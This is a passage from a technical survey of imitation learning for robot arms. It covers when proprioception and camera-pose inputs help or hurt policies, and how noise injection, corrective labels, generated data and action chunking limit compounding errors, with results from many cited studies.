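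The demonstrations were deliberately narrow, with a fixed table height and little variation in object positions, so these figures show the problem at its worst. In their one test with more varied demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 at each of ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, but the policy with proprioception still succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights were outside the recorded range, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform at a new height within it.

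### Relative actions and a full view

Removing proprioception worked only when the policy commanded gripper movements relative to the current pose. With absolute gripper poses, absolute joint angles or relative joint angles, success at new positions was zero. Absolute commands fail because they repeat the height used in the demonstrations. Relative joint angles fail because the same change of angle moves the gripper differently in different arm positions. For example, turning a 50 cm arm segment by 0.1 radians raises its tip by 5 cm if the segment is horizontal, but by only 2.3 cm if it points 60° upwards. A policy without joint readings may not be able to tell how far the tip will rise.

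The cameras also have to show everything the task requires. Without proprioception, a policy with only an overhead camera succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights and 13% at new horizontal positions. Adding two wrist cameras with a 120° field of view, above and below the gripper, raised these figures to 98% and 58%. Removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100%. With the table at 100 cm, the policy failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. The wrist cameras move with the gripper, so they can still get a familiar view of the pen holder, whereas the overhead image changes when the table moves.

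This arrangement makes the policy rely more on its images. Zhao and colleagues warn that moving the robot and table to a new background may require more fine-tuning. Removing proprioception can therefore reduce the harm from a layout shift, but the policy remains vulnerable to a sensing shift.

### Tasks that need the arm's readings

Some tasks need more precision than the images provide, or involve a target that is hidden at a critical moment. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that proprioception can help with such tasks if training prevents the policy from neglecting vision. They explain that a typical policy adds the contributions of the images and the proprioceptive readings, and training compares the result with the operator's action. Once the readings account for most of the action, little error remains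 to train the image encoder.

Neglecting vision matters most when the robot changes from one movement to another, because it then has to locate its target. Lu and colleagues tested this in simulation by having an image-only policy assemble two parts and replacing its actions for ten steps with those of a policy that also received proprioception. The replacement did little harm during a steady movement but noticeably lowered success when the movement was changing.

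Their remedy slows the learning of the proprioceptive branch at those moments. If ω stands for the branch's weights, η for the learning rate and λ for a constant, each update is

ω ← ω − λ(1 − ρ)η∇L,

where ρ is the estimated probability that the movement is changing. A small network estimates ρ from the recorded proprioception, so nobody has to label the demonstrations.

| Task | Images only | Images and proprioception | Both, with slowed learning |
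|---|---|---|---|
| Threading, simulated | 43.6% | 33.2% | 53.0% |
| Pushing past a wall, simulated | 63.2% | 54.4% | 73.6% |
| Bin picking, new object positions, simulated | 59% | 32% | 67% |
| Six real tasks | 76 of 120 | 52 of 120 | 99 of 120 |

The improvement is clear, but its cause is less certain. The published algorithm averages ρ over each training batch, and with 128 random samples per batch, that average would hardly vary. Some of the benefit may therefore come from slowing the proprioceptive branch throughout training rather than at the intended moments. Hiding the readings at random worked better for pushing past a wall, with 79.2% success, but worse in the other simulated tasks.

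### Measuring from the start of the episode

Another option is to keep the readings but measure them from where the robot started. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tried this with an arm that moves along two rails behind convenience-store shelves and stands fallen bottles upright. If s_t is the arm's position on the rails at step t, the policy receives

s′_t = s_t − s_0,

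and its commands use the same origin. The researchers trained three versions of ACT on 2,500 demonstrations.

| Rail position | Familiar shelf positions | New shelf positions | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Removed, with actions relative to the current position | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The absolute policy moved so dangerously at new positions that the researchers stopped the test and scored it as zero. With roughly 20 attempts per cell, chance could explain the difference in success between using the relative encoding and omitting the rail position. The relative encoding also scored higher on partial completion, with 3.30 out of 4 against 2.25 at familiar positions. A relative reading still shows how far the arm has moved, which may help the policy place the bottle precisely.

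Relative readings remove the shortcut only if the starting point moves with the object. In the mug example, the gripper always descended 25 cm before closing. If the table and the gripper's starting position both rise by 10 cm, descending 25 cm is still right. If only the table rises, the gripper again ends up 10 cm too low.

The starting pose can also become a cue for a larger decision, such as which hand to use. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) trained a humanoid to put an apple on a plate, using GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia. The first set of 306 demonstrations used two starting poses, one for apples on the left or in the centre and the other for apples on the right or in the centre. A new set of 304 demonstrations used eight poses, each with apples on both sides. Averaged over six test poses, success rose from 5.8% to 63.3% with a head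 camera, and from 14.2% to 72.5% with wrist cameras as well. Breaking the link between starting pose and apple position therefore greatly improved success without more demonstrations.

Even after this change, one unfamiliar starting pose made the robot reach for apples on the left with its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts. Jung and Park copied two of the right arm's joint angles from a similar pose that did not cause the problem, and the wrong-hand attempts fell to 0 of 4. When they copied two other joint angles instead, the robot still used the wrong hand in 9 of 9 attempts. Removing proprioception might not have fixed the problem, because the arm is also visible in the camera images. When they blanked the right wrist camera, wrong-hand attempts fell from 97.1% to 40.5%. The study covers one task and one robot, but it suggests that varied starting poses are needed whichever encoding the engineer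 chooses.

### When a camera fails

Proprioception can also serve as a backup when a camera fails. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception, then either blacked out one camera or froze its image. The table gives success on one group of LIBERO tasks when the fault was present from the start.

| Fault | π0.5 with proprioception | π0.5 without | GR00T with proprioception | GR00T without |
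|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Outside camera black | 23.3% | 12.7% | 44.7% | 32.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Outside camera frozen | 2.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Proprioception helped when cameras went black but hardly at all when their images froze. A frozen image looks valid but shows an outdated scene. With frozen images, the policies' commands at first closely matched those they gave with working cameras, but after about 50 steps they bore almost no resemblance to them. Freezing was also more dangerous than blackout. When the wrist camera froze, π0.5 with proprioception pushed other objects out of place in 42.7% of episodes, compared with 5.3% when that camera went black.

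The timing of the fault matters too. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 succeeded in 69.3% of episodes with proprioception and 42.7% without. When the camera went black at that point, proprioception reduced the share of episodes in which the arm dropped the object from 28.7% to 4.0%. On a real arm, when the outside camera was faulty from the start, π0.5 with proprioception succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with a black image and 5 of 10 with a frozen one. Without proprioception, it failed every time. So proprioception can help with a frozen image if the other camera still provides enough information.

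Suh and colleagues also erased parts of the scene from one camera's image and found that proprioception can make up for a missing view of the robot, but not of the objects. When they erased most of the arm from the outside view, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of episodes with proprioception and 18.7% without. When they erased the objects from the wrist view, it succeeded in 2.7% either way.

### Choosing what to include

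Proprioception helps the policy when it supplies information about the right action that the images lack, but harms it if it also predicts object positions in the demonstrations and that relationship changes in deployment. The choice therefore differs across the following situations.

| Situation | Suggested input |
|---|---|
| The cameras show the gripper and target throughout, but the demonstrations cover few heights or positions | No proprioception, with gripper actions relative to the current pose |
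| The robot's base moves between episodes and starts in roughly the same place relative to the object | Proprioception relative to the start of the episode |
| The task needs great precision, something blocks the view, or a camera may fail | Proprioception, with varied starting poses and training that limits its influence |
| The policy has to output joint angles | Proprioception, with demonstrations at varied heights and positions |

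Before running the robot, an engineer can check for the shortcut by training a small network to predict the operator's actions from proprioception alone. Accurate predictions during a steady movement are harmless, since the arm usually keeps going the same way. But if the network also predicts where the gripper closes, the readings indicate where the mug was. After training the full policy, the engineer can repeat the LIBERO-RIG check by adding 10 cm to the reported height while keeping the image the same. If a relative gripper command then changes greatly, the policy relies on absolute height.

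### Telling the policy where the camera is

The correct command for a given image depends on the camera's pose. A mug may appear to the left of the gripper from the front of the table and to the right from the back, although the correct command in the robot's coordinates is the same. π0 can fail after a much smaller change in viewpoint. When Li, Jiang and colleagues trained it from a single viewpoint in simulation, turning the camera by 15° reduced its success rate from 65.3% to 6.3% (*From Fixed to Free Cameras*, 2026).

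Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, supply the camera's pose as a ray embedding. Each pixel records light that arrived along a straight line, and six numbers called Plücker coordinates describe that line:

r = (d, m), with m = p × d.

Here d is the line's direction, of length one, and p is any point on the line, such as the camera's centre. Every point on the line gives the same m, because moving p along the line leaves p × d unchanged. The length of m is the line's distance from the origin. For example, suppose the origin is the robot's base and a camera 1 metre above it looks straight down. The central pixel then has d = (0, 0, −1) and m = (0, 0, 0), because its line passes through the base. Moving the camera 20 cm along the x-axis changes m to (0, 0.2, 0).

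Calculating d for every pixel requires the camera's position and orientation (its extrinsics) and properties such as its focal length (its intrinsics). The result is an image-sized map with six values per pixel. A network trained from scratch can take these as six extra colour channels. For a pretrained image encoder, Jiang and colleagues process the map in a small separate network, then combine its features with the encoder's. Giving the policy the pose as a single matrix instead of a per-pixel map brought no observable benefit.

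Policies can also infer the camera's pose themselves, but sometimes from unreliable cues. Jiang and colleagues built two versions of six simulated tasks, both with varied camera positions. In the fixed version, the robot always stood in the same place relative to the table and floor. In the randomised version, they varied the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor. Without the camera's pose, ACT did worse in the randomised version of every task. This suggests that it had been inferring the pose from the table and floor, which works only if the robot's position relative to them is fixed. Supplying the pose helped in both versions, but more in the randomised one.

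| Policy | Average success without camera pose | With camera pose |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25.4% | 35.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| SmolVLA | 31.3% | 43.1% |

The gains from adding the camera pose varied widely across tasks. SmolVLA improved from 19.6% to 54.4% at lifting a block, but only from 27.6% to 30.4% at rolling a ball. In one task, policies without the pose needed several times as many training cameras to match those with it. The pose also improved results on a real arm, where green cloth hid the background.

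Supplying the rays does not ensure that the policy uses them well. *PAIR* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that gives images similar features when the gripper is in a similar pose, even if the cameras are in different places. Proprioception thus becomes a training signal for the image encoder as well as an input. This loss can conflict with the images if the encoder has no information about where the camera is. For example, if the arm and the camera both turn by 30° around the base, the gripper looks the same but its pose has changed, which the encoder can detect only if it has the rays.

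| SmolVLA under new viewpoints | LIBERO, simulated | Three real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 81.4% | 31.1% |
| Rays only | 83.3% | 32.2% |
| Added loss only | 83.9% | 38.9% |
| Both | 88.9% | 57.8% |

With 90 real rollouts per row, rays alone made no measurable difference, but the combination clearly did. These results differ from Jiang and colleagues' real tests, possibly because their cloth removed the background cues that a policy could otherwise use.

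### Learning movements that look alike from every camera

A policy guided by view-invariant latent actions does not need the camera pose during deployment. A latent action is a short code that a network computes from two images taken a few steps apart to describe what changed between them. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (Jeong, Chun and Kim, 2026) trains these codes to be similar whenever the recorded robot actions are similar, whichever camera filmed them. A second network learns to predict the code from the current image alone, and its output guides the policy. The reasoning is that less information has to stay constant across viewpoints when the code describes the movement than when it describes the whole scene.

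In five simulated tasks with ten training viewpoints, the VILA method averaged 41.7% success from 15 new viewpoints, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary image encoder and 9.2% for a policy given the camera's pose. However, the pose-conditioned policy averaged only 20.5% from the viewpoints it had trained on, while the ordinary encoder averaged 67.3%. The pose-conditioned policy had evidently failed to learn most of the tasks, so its low score is only weak evidence that knowing the pose doesn't help with new viewpoints.

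VILA needs training images from several viewpoints. For two tasks on a real arm, Jeong and colleagues had only one camera, so they generated the other views with an image model. VILA succeeded in 63.3% and 85% of attempts from new viewpoints, compared with 3.3% and 0% for the ordinary encoder. The generated views differed from the original by at most 5° and 5 cm in each direction, so these results apply only to small changes in camera position and angle.

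### When the calibration is wrong

An engineer can usually read a camera's intrinsics from its software, but *RayViT* (2026) points out that the extrinsics require calibration. A knock to the camera after calibration makes the supplied pose wrong. How much the error matters depends on how the policy uses the pose.

*VersaCamVLA* (2026) directly tested the effect of inaccurate camera poses in simulation by adding random errors that stayed constant within each episode. Errors with a standard deviation of 20 mm and 2° per axis lowered average success only from 52.56% to 52.13%. *Spatially Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) calibrated a real camera once and reports no noticeable loss of performance from the small shifts that followed. As with reworded instructions, a small drop may only mean that the policy ignores the input. Supplying a grossly wrong pose would help to show whether it does.

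Errors in the camera pose matter more when software uses the pose to convert positions between coordinate frames. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) notes that the cameras in robot datasets are often poorly calibrated, and that the distance between camera and gripper magnifies the error. The resulting shift may be larger than the movement the policy is learning to predict. The paper therefore removes the distance-dependent term from its training target.

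Relative movements avoid part of the problem. Li and colleagues built CamVLA, which predicts a movement in the camera's coordinates and also estimates the camera's pose from the image, so it needs no calibration during deployment. If R is the camera's rotation and τ its position, a point p_c in camera coordinates lies at Rp_c + τ in the robot's coordinates. Subtracting the start of a movement from its end cancels τ:

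Δp_robot = RΔp_c.

Only errors in the camera's estimated rotation therefore affect the movement, not errors in its estimated position. In tests with real cameras turned by 15°, CamVLA's estimates were wrong by an average of 27 cm in position and 9.4° in rotation. The rotation error turns every movement, like the rotated commands in LIBERO-RIG, although the policy may be able to correct the error using later images. With π0 as the underlying model, CamVLA succeeded in 29.3% of attempts at this angle, compared with 16.0% for π0 alone.

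Even with the true camera pose, a policy still needs training on varied viewpoints to handle new ones. In simulation, CamVLA given that pose succeeded in 52.3% of attempts from new viewpoints when the training cameras were 15° apart, but in only 26.3% when they were 45° apart.

When a policy relied on a supplied camera pose, Lee and colleagues re-estimated that pose from printed markers at the start of every real rollout. A quicker check is to project the gripper's known position into the camera image. If the projected point misses the gripper, the camera has moved or the original calibration was wrong.

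## Training for the states that the policy's own errors reach

Even with well-chosen inputs, a policy makes small errors that carry the arm to positions the operator never recorded. The quadratic bound described earlier treats each action as either right or wrong, but gripper movements are continuous, so the policy gets almost every one slightly wrong. The outcome depends on whether those errors die out or build up.

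### When a deviation shrinks and when it grows

Let e_t be the gripper's sideways distance from the operator's path at step t. Suppose that each step multiplies this deviation by a factor λ, and that the policy adds a new error of 1 mm:

e_{t+1} = λe_t + 1 mm.

If the gripper starts on the path, its deviation develops as follows.

| Factor λ | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
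| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.3 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 98 mm | 1,164 mm |

With λ = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10 mm, however long the task lasts, but with λ = 1.1 it passes a metre within 50 steps. A more accurate policy doesn't help much when λ = 1.1. Halving the new error at each step halves the deviation, but the deviation doubles about every seven steps, so it reaches the same size only about seven steps later.

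The factor λ depends on both the physics and the policy's reaction. Suppose a deviation e would grow by 10% per step without correction, and the policy responds by moving sideways by −ke. Then λ = 1.1 − k, and an operator who fully corrects every deviation has k = 1.1. But if the operator stayed on the path in every demonstration, e was always zero, so every value of k fits the recordings equally well.

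It seems natural to expect trouble only where the physics amplifies deviations. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even in systems where deviations die out by themselves. Their proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one such pair, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and if the robot does nothing, their next values are

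system 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y, y′ = −0.75x

system 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y, y′ = 0.

If the robot does nothing, any deviation eventually dies out in both systems. In system 1, this is because the influence of y keeps x in check. The expert adds −0.75y to cancel the influence of y, so x is always 0 in the demonstrations. A policy that copies this action also needs the right response to x. A linear policy can respond by adding some multiple ax, which makes the next value of x (1.5 + a)x in system 1 and (a − 0.875)x in system 2. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1, but between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2. No value works in both, and the demonstrations do not show which system the robot is in.

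For a family of problems built on this idea, the error in deployment is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, doesn't know the dynamics, and produces a smooth policy that acts on the current state, with any randomness the same in every state. If deviations can also grow by themselves, in some problems no policy learned from the expert's recordings avoids exponential growth.

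This does not contradict the bound of Foster and colleagues, which limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert at all. With continuous actions, a policy can stay very close to the expert's action in every state but almost never match it exactly, so the chance of some departure is close to 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of their construction. Rollout error rose during training while validation loss fell, and random actions led to smaller deviations than any learned policy. Both the proof and the simulation concern systems designed to be difficult, so they don't show that a typical robot task behaves this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough around the usual path.

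### Disturbing the operator during recording

Noise injection is one way to spread out those states. In the mug task, the operator commands the gripper to move straight ahead, and the computer adds a 3 mm push to the left before the arm executes the command. The next image shows the gripper off course, and the operator steers it back. The computer records the operator's commands without the pushes, so the data contain the recovery but don't teach the policy to make the error. In the pair of systems above, one disturbed step would be enough to tell them apart, because at x = 1 and y = 0 the expert adds −1.5 to x in system 1 and 0.875 in system 2.

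Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, developed this method for imitation learning. Their main concern was choosing noise that resembles the errors of the trained policy. They record a few undisturbed demonstrations, train a first policy, and compute the difference d_t between its action and the operator's at each recorded step. The noise for the next demonstrations then has the covariance

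S = (c/T) Σ_t d_t d_tᵀ.

If the first policy errs by about 4 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically, the pushes are four times as large sideways as vertically. The constant c makes the pushes larger than the measured errors, because a policy usually errs more in its own rollouts than on the demonstrations.

In one experiment, four people taught a robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a bottle of mustard. For each method, each person's policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 of which were always recorded without noise. Average success was 49% when the other 30 were also recorded without noise, 79% when they were recorded with noise at c = 3, and 72% at c = 6. Noise injection therefore improved success without adding demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the operators.

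Disturbing the expert also avoids running an unfinished policy on the robot, which DAgger requires. The two methods performed similarly on four simulated walking and running tasks. During data collection for the humanoid task, the disturbed expert earned only 5% less reward than usual, whereas DAgger's policies earned over 80% less than the expert.

### Why one round of recording can be enough

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a guarantee for noise injection. Let E_demo be the policy's total squared action error on the recorded trajectories, and E_rollout the total squared difference between its rollout and the expert's, capped at 1 per step. If σ is the size of the noise, then

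E_rollout ≤ (KT/σ²) E_demo,

where K depends on the system but not on the number of steps T. The error can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the task, but not exponentially. The guarantee has four conditions:

1. The expert returns to its usual path after a small disturbance.
2. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy all respond smoothly to changes in the state.
3. The noise stays below a limit that depends on how smooth they are.
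4. Half of the recordings are undisturbed.

Deviations may grow by themselves, as long as the expert can correct them.

The expert needs to provide data only once because the injected noise and the policy's errors both reach the robot through its actions, and the physics then amplifies them in the same directions. The noise therefore produces the widest range of examples in the directions where the policy's errors would grow fastest. It produces little variation where disturbances die out, but the policy needs few examples there. In theory, this removes the need to query the expert about each new policy's states, although Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated queries would add in practice.

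The undisturbed recordings matter because noise doesn't always average out. If a sideways push in either direction makes the arm sag slightly, equal pushes to the left and right still lower its average path. A policy trained only on disturbed recordings may then be inaccurate on the path it should follow. Zhang and colleagues found in simulation that the exact share of undisturbed recordings made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones, but that recording the intended commands was essential. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, strong noise improved performance when the labels were the intended commands but severely reduced it when they were the disturbed ones.

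In their tests on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, noise of the same size in every direction worked about as well as DAgger and DART, or better, whereas Laskey and colleagues had found that such noise led to unsafe policies. The size of the noise probably explains much of this disagreement. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for every motor command without tuning it. The strong noise in HalfCheetah was only about 0.4 per command, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the training data also included undisturbed recordings.

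Contact with objects makes the smoothness condition harder to meet, since a mug may stay upright after one push and fall after a slightly stronger one. If the noise is too small to knock the mug over, the recordings won't include a fallen mug. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for highly dexterous tasks.

### Adding corrections to existing recordings

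An engineer who already has demonstrations can't reproduce the effect of noise injection by shifting a recorded gripper position 3 mm to the left and keeping the recorded action, because this doesn't teach the policy to recover. The recorded action was to move straight ahead, so the policy learns to move straight ahead from the new position too, which corresponds to k = 0 in the earlier example. If deviations grow by 10% per step, the gripper then drifts further away. Keeping the action makes sense if only the measurement is wrong, as with the small keypoint errors that Lips and colleagues simulated, but the action has to change if the gripper has really moved.

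Corrective labels supply that change. *CCIL* (2023) first trains a model f on the demonstrations to predict how an action changes the state. For each recorded state s_t, it then looks for a nearby state s′ and an action a′ such that

s′ + f(s′, a′) ≈ s_t.

Suppose the model predicts that the gripper covers 90% of the commanded distance. For a position 3 mm left of the recorded one, the corrective action is then 3.3 mm to the right. Behaviour cloning uses this new pair of position and action like any other demonstration, and nobody has to operate the robot again.

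The model learns from the same demonstrations, so its predictions are reliable only near them. *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (2024) therefore limits how far a generated state may lie from the recorded one. Training also encourages the model's predictions to change smoothly with its input, so that a small step away from the data causes only a small error. The method suits small deviations, but it can't teach the robot to pick up a fallen mug if no demonstration shows one.

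### Setting the noise from the policy's own errors

The engineer still has to decide how far to shift the recorded states. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, estimate this from the policy itself. They start with behaviour cloning, let an expert take over during rollouts when necessary, and add shifted copies of the takeover recordings to the training data. They estimate the direction and size of the noise separately.

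To find the direction, they give the policy recorded observations and compare its predicted action chunks with what the expert did next. To find the size, they need to know how far the policy drifts when it acts for itself. But the policy may choose a different route, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and then its distance from the expert's path isn't a useful measure of error. Averaging the policy's and the expert's actions doesn't help either, because a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right hits the obstacle.

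Wang and Kantor avoid this by using the noise-removal process of diffusion policies. They add a limited amount of noise to the expert's action and let the policy remove it, which gives a plausible action between the expert's and the policy's own. In a simulator, they run the robot with different amounts of noise and measure how far from the expert's path it settles. They estimate the policy's own error by extrapolating these distances to the case where nothing remains of the expert's action. They then sample shifted states within that range and label each with a smooth movement back to the recorded path.

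They compared the method with fixed amounts of noise on a simulated three-joint arm that had to reach a target through clutter. Behaviour cloning on the original 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. The table shows success rates after one and five rounds of takeovers, with the noise measured in multiples of the distance a joint typically moves in one step.

| Noise in the shifted copies | Round 1 | Round 5 | Average of five rounds |
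|---|---|---|---|
| No shifted copies | 79.9% | 87.3% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 89.1% | 85.9% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 87.1% | 85.5% |
| 12 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% | 84.1% |
| Estimated from the policy | 82.0% | 89.3% | 86.3% |

The estimated noise did about as well as the best fixed level, so its main benefit is avoiding the need to train a policy for each candidate level. On average, every fixed level also beat having no shifted copies, which suggests that corrective labels help even if the noise is poorly chosen. As the policy improved, the best fixed level fell from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth. The estimate stayed near 4, which may explain why it was not the best choice in the first round. All the policies had also trained with slightly noisy observations and unchanged actions, so the corrective labels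 gave a benefit beyond that of such noise.

The evidence is weaker for policies that use images. In a photorealistic simulation of reaching a lever inside an engine, the method raised success from 57.4% to 68.8% after one round and from 58.1% to 63.4% after two. The standard errors were between 4 and 6 points, so chance could explain the second difference. The software shifted the joint positions but kept the original images, so the two inputs no longer matched. Pan and colleagues avoided this mismatch by rendering a new view for each new gripper pose.

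In both tasks the expert was a path-planning program. The method also assumes that software can find a movement between two nearby states. Finding one is fairly easy for an arm moving through free space, but much harder when the arm has to recover its grip on a slipping mug.

### Generating observations and actions together

Another way to keep observations and actions consistent is to generate both with one model. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) introduced JointAug, which trains a generative model on the pairs of observations and actions in the demonstrations. The policy then learns from equal amounts of real and generated pairs. To avoid near-copies of the demonstrations, Sun and colleagues use versions of the generator saved around when it starts to memorise them.

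JointAug is designed for a problem that a policy's average success rate can hide. Suppose an early version of a policy succeeds 40% of the time from every starting position. A later version succeeds 90% of the time from half of them and never from the rest. The later version has a higher average (45%), but if the robot gets ten attempts from each starting position, the early version succeeds at least once from about 99% of them and the later version from only 50%. This matters if reinforcement learning will follow, because the robot needs some successes to learn from.

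Policies trained on 200 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks usually showed this decline late in training. JointAug prevented it, and single-attempt success stayed the same or improved. PostBC, an earlier method that adds noise to the actions but leaves the observations unchanged, also preserved success within ten attempts. However, it lowered single-attempt success on some tasks, probably because the altered actions no longer suited the observations.

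JointAug's generator imitates the demonstrations, so it can fill gaps between recorded situations, but it has no information about mistakes the operator never made. JointAug is therefore not a method for teaching recovery. Noise injection and corrective labels, by contrast, are designed to add states beside the operator's path.

### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking, in which the policy executes several actions before the next observation, can limit the growth of errors without any change to the data. Frequent feedback normally helps a controller correct its errors, but it makes them worse if the policy reacts to deviations in the wrong way.

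The argument of Zhang and colleagues applies when deviations shrink by themselves during a fixed sequence of commands. In a simplified version, each wrong reaction multiplies the deviation by at most M, and each step without a reaction multiplies it by ρ < 1. A chunk of n actions leaves the deviation smaller than before if Mρⁿ < 1, or

n > ln M / ln(1/ρ).

With M = 3 and ρ = 0.9, 11 steps are enough. If the wrong reaction is three times as strong, so that M = 9, the required length rises only to 21. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, sufficiently long chunks keep the rollout error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

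Whether deviations shrink depends on how the robot executes commands. If the policy specifies gripper positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, the controller corrects small disturbances even when the policy isn't receiving new observations. Without such a controller, action chunks can make performance much worse, as they did in HalfCheetah, where the policy commands the motors directly. Noise injection improved performance there.

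Zhang and colleagues also tested chunks on a simulated arm that had to hang up a tool. The policies received the exact state, and the expert always gave the same action in the same state, so neither hidden information nor inconsistent demonstrations could explain a benefit. Executing a few more actions from each chunk raised success sharply, while training the policy to predict longer chunks had a smaller effect. Mark and colleagues had found that predicting longer chunks helped even when the robot executed the same number of actions. However, their policies received long histories of images, so part of the benefit may have come from learning to use those histories better.

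### Acting on old observations

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, questioned whether the robot has to execute an uninterrupted sequence. They trained diffusion policies to predict 20 actions from each observation and used the same predictions in different ways. A delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. With a delay of five steps, for example, the robot executes the sixth action of the chunk predicted five steps earlier.

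| Success rate | Current observation | Chunk | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| Robomimic, can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Robomimic, square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Robomimic, transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
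| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

A fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better on the LIBERO tasks, but gave only part of the benefit of chunks on the Robomimic tasks. The researchers chose the best chunk length and the best delay for each benchmark, which favours both methods over acting on the current observation, but most of the differences are too large for this to explain.

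Old observations help partly because people's actions don't depend only on what is currently visible. In a LIBERO task, the operators moved the gripper to a drawer handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't predict when to start pulling. An image from before the pause shows the arm still approaching, which helps the policy time the pull. Across LIBERO-90, the recorded actions were easiest to predict from observations about ten steps old. But this can't be the whole explanation, because chunks didn't consistently help most on the tasks where old observations predicted the actions better.

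Old observations also contain fewer of the policy's own errors. If the gripper has drifted over the last ten steps, an image from ten steps ago looks more like the demonstrations than the current one. Lazzati and colleagues proved that in their worst case, errors grow by a factor of about 2^T over T steps if the policy acts on the current state. With chunks or delays of k steps, the bound is about (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the policy predicts later actions as accurately as immediate ones. For T = 20 and k = 10, the factors are roughly a million and 121. Growth is only quadratic if the policy commands absolute positions and the arm reaches them almost exactly.

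These results narrow the stability argument but don't refute it. Zhang and colleagues showed that uninterrupted chunks are sufficient under certain conditions, and the delayed policies show that they are often unnecessary. In both accounts, the policy benefits from not reacting immediately to its latest deviation, and both proofs assume a limit on how strongly the physics can amplify deviations.

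The remaining benefit on the Robomimic tasks resembles that of an ensemble, a group of models that make separate predictions. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from observations made at many different earlier steps, which makes it similar to a group of policies with different delays. To test this, Lazzati and colleagues drew a new random delay at every step, and this method nearly matched chunking in every row of the table. Training several chunking policies and combining their predictions did better still, raising success on the transport task from 12.6% to 41.5%, but it required training and running several networks.

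The ensemble explanation is incomplete. Ensembles often work by averaging, but when the researchers averaged the predictions made from observations of different ages, success at hanging a tool was only 42.2%, compared with 71.8% for random delays. Switching between the predictions matters for some reason that the experiments don't establish.

The findings held on a real robot arm in three tasks, including taking bread out of a toaster. Over 50 rollouts per method and task, policies that acted on the latest observation did worst. A fixed five-step delay did better but did not generally match chunks, while random delays did at least as well as chunks. These tests ran at 15 actions per second, and at 50 to 60, delayed policies could not replace chunks. Performance improved considerably when the policy treated groups of five actions as one, possibly because people adjust their movements only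 a few times per second, so successive recorded actions belong together.

### The cost in slower reactions

At 15 actions per second, a chunk of ten actions takes 0.67 seconds. If somebody moves the mug just after the policy receives an image, the arm keeps moving towards the old position for up to 0.67 seconds. A mug sliding at 10 cm per second would travel almost 7 cm in that time. With a fixed delay of five steps, the arm begins to respond within 0.4 seconds, but every action is based on an image that is a third of a second old.

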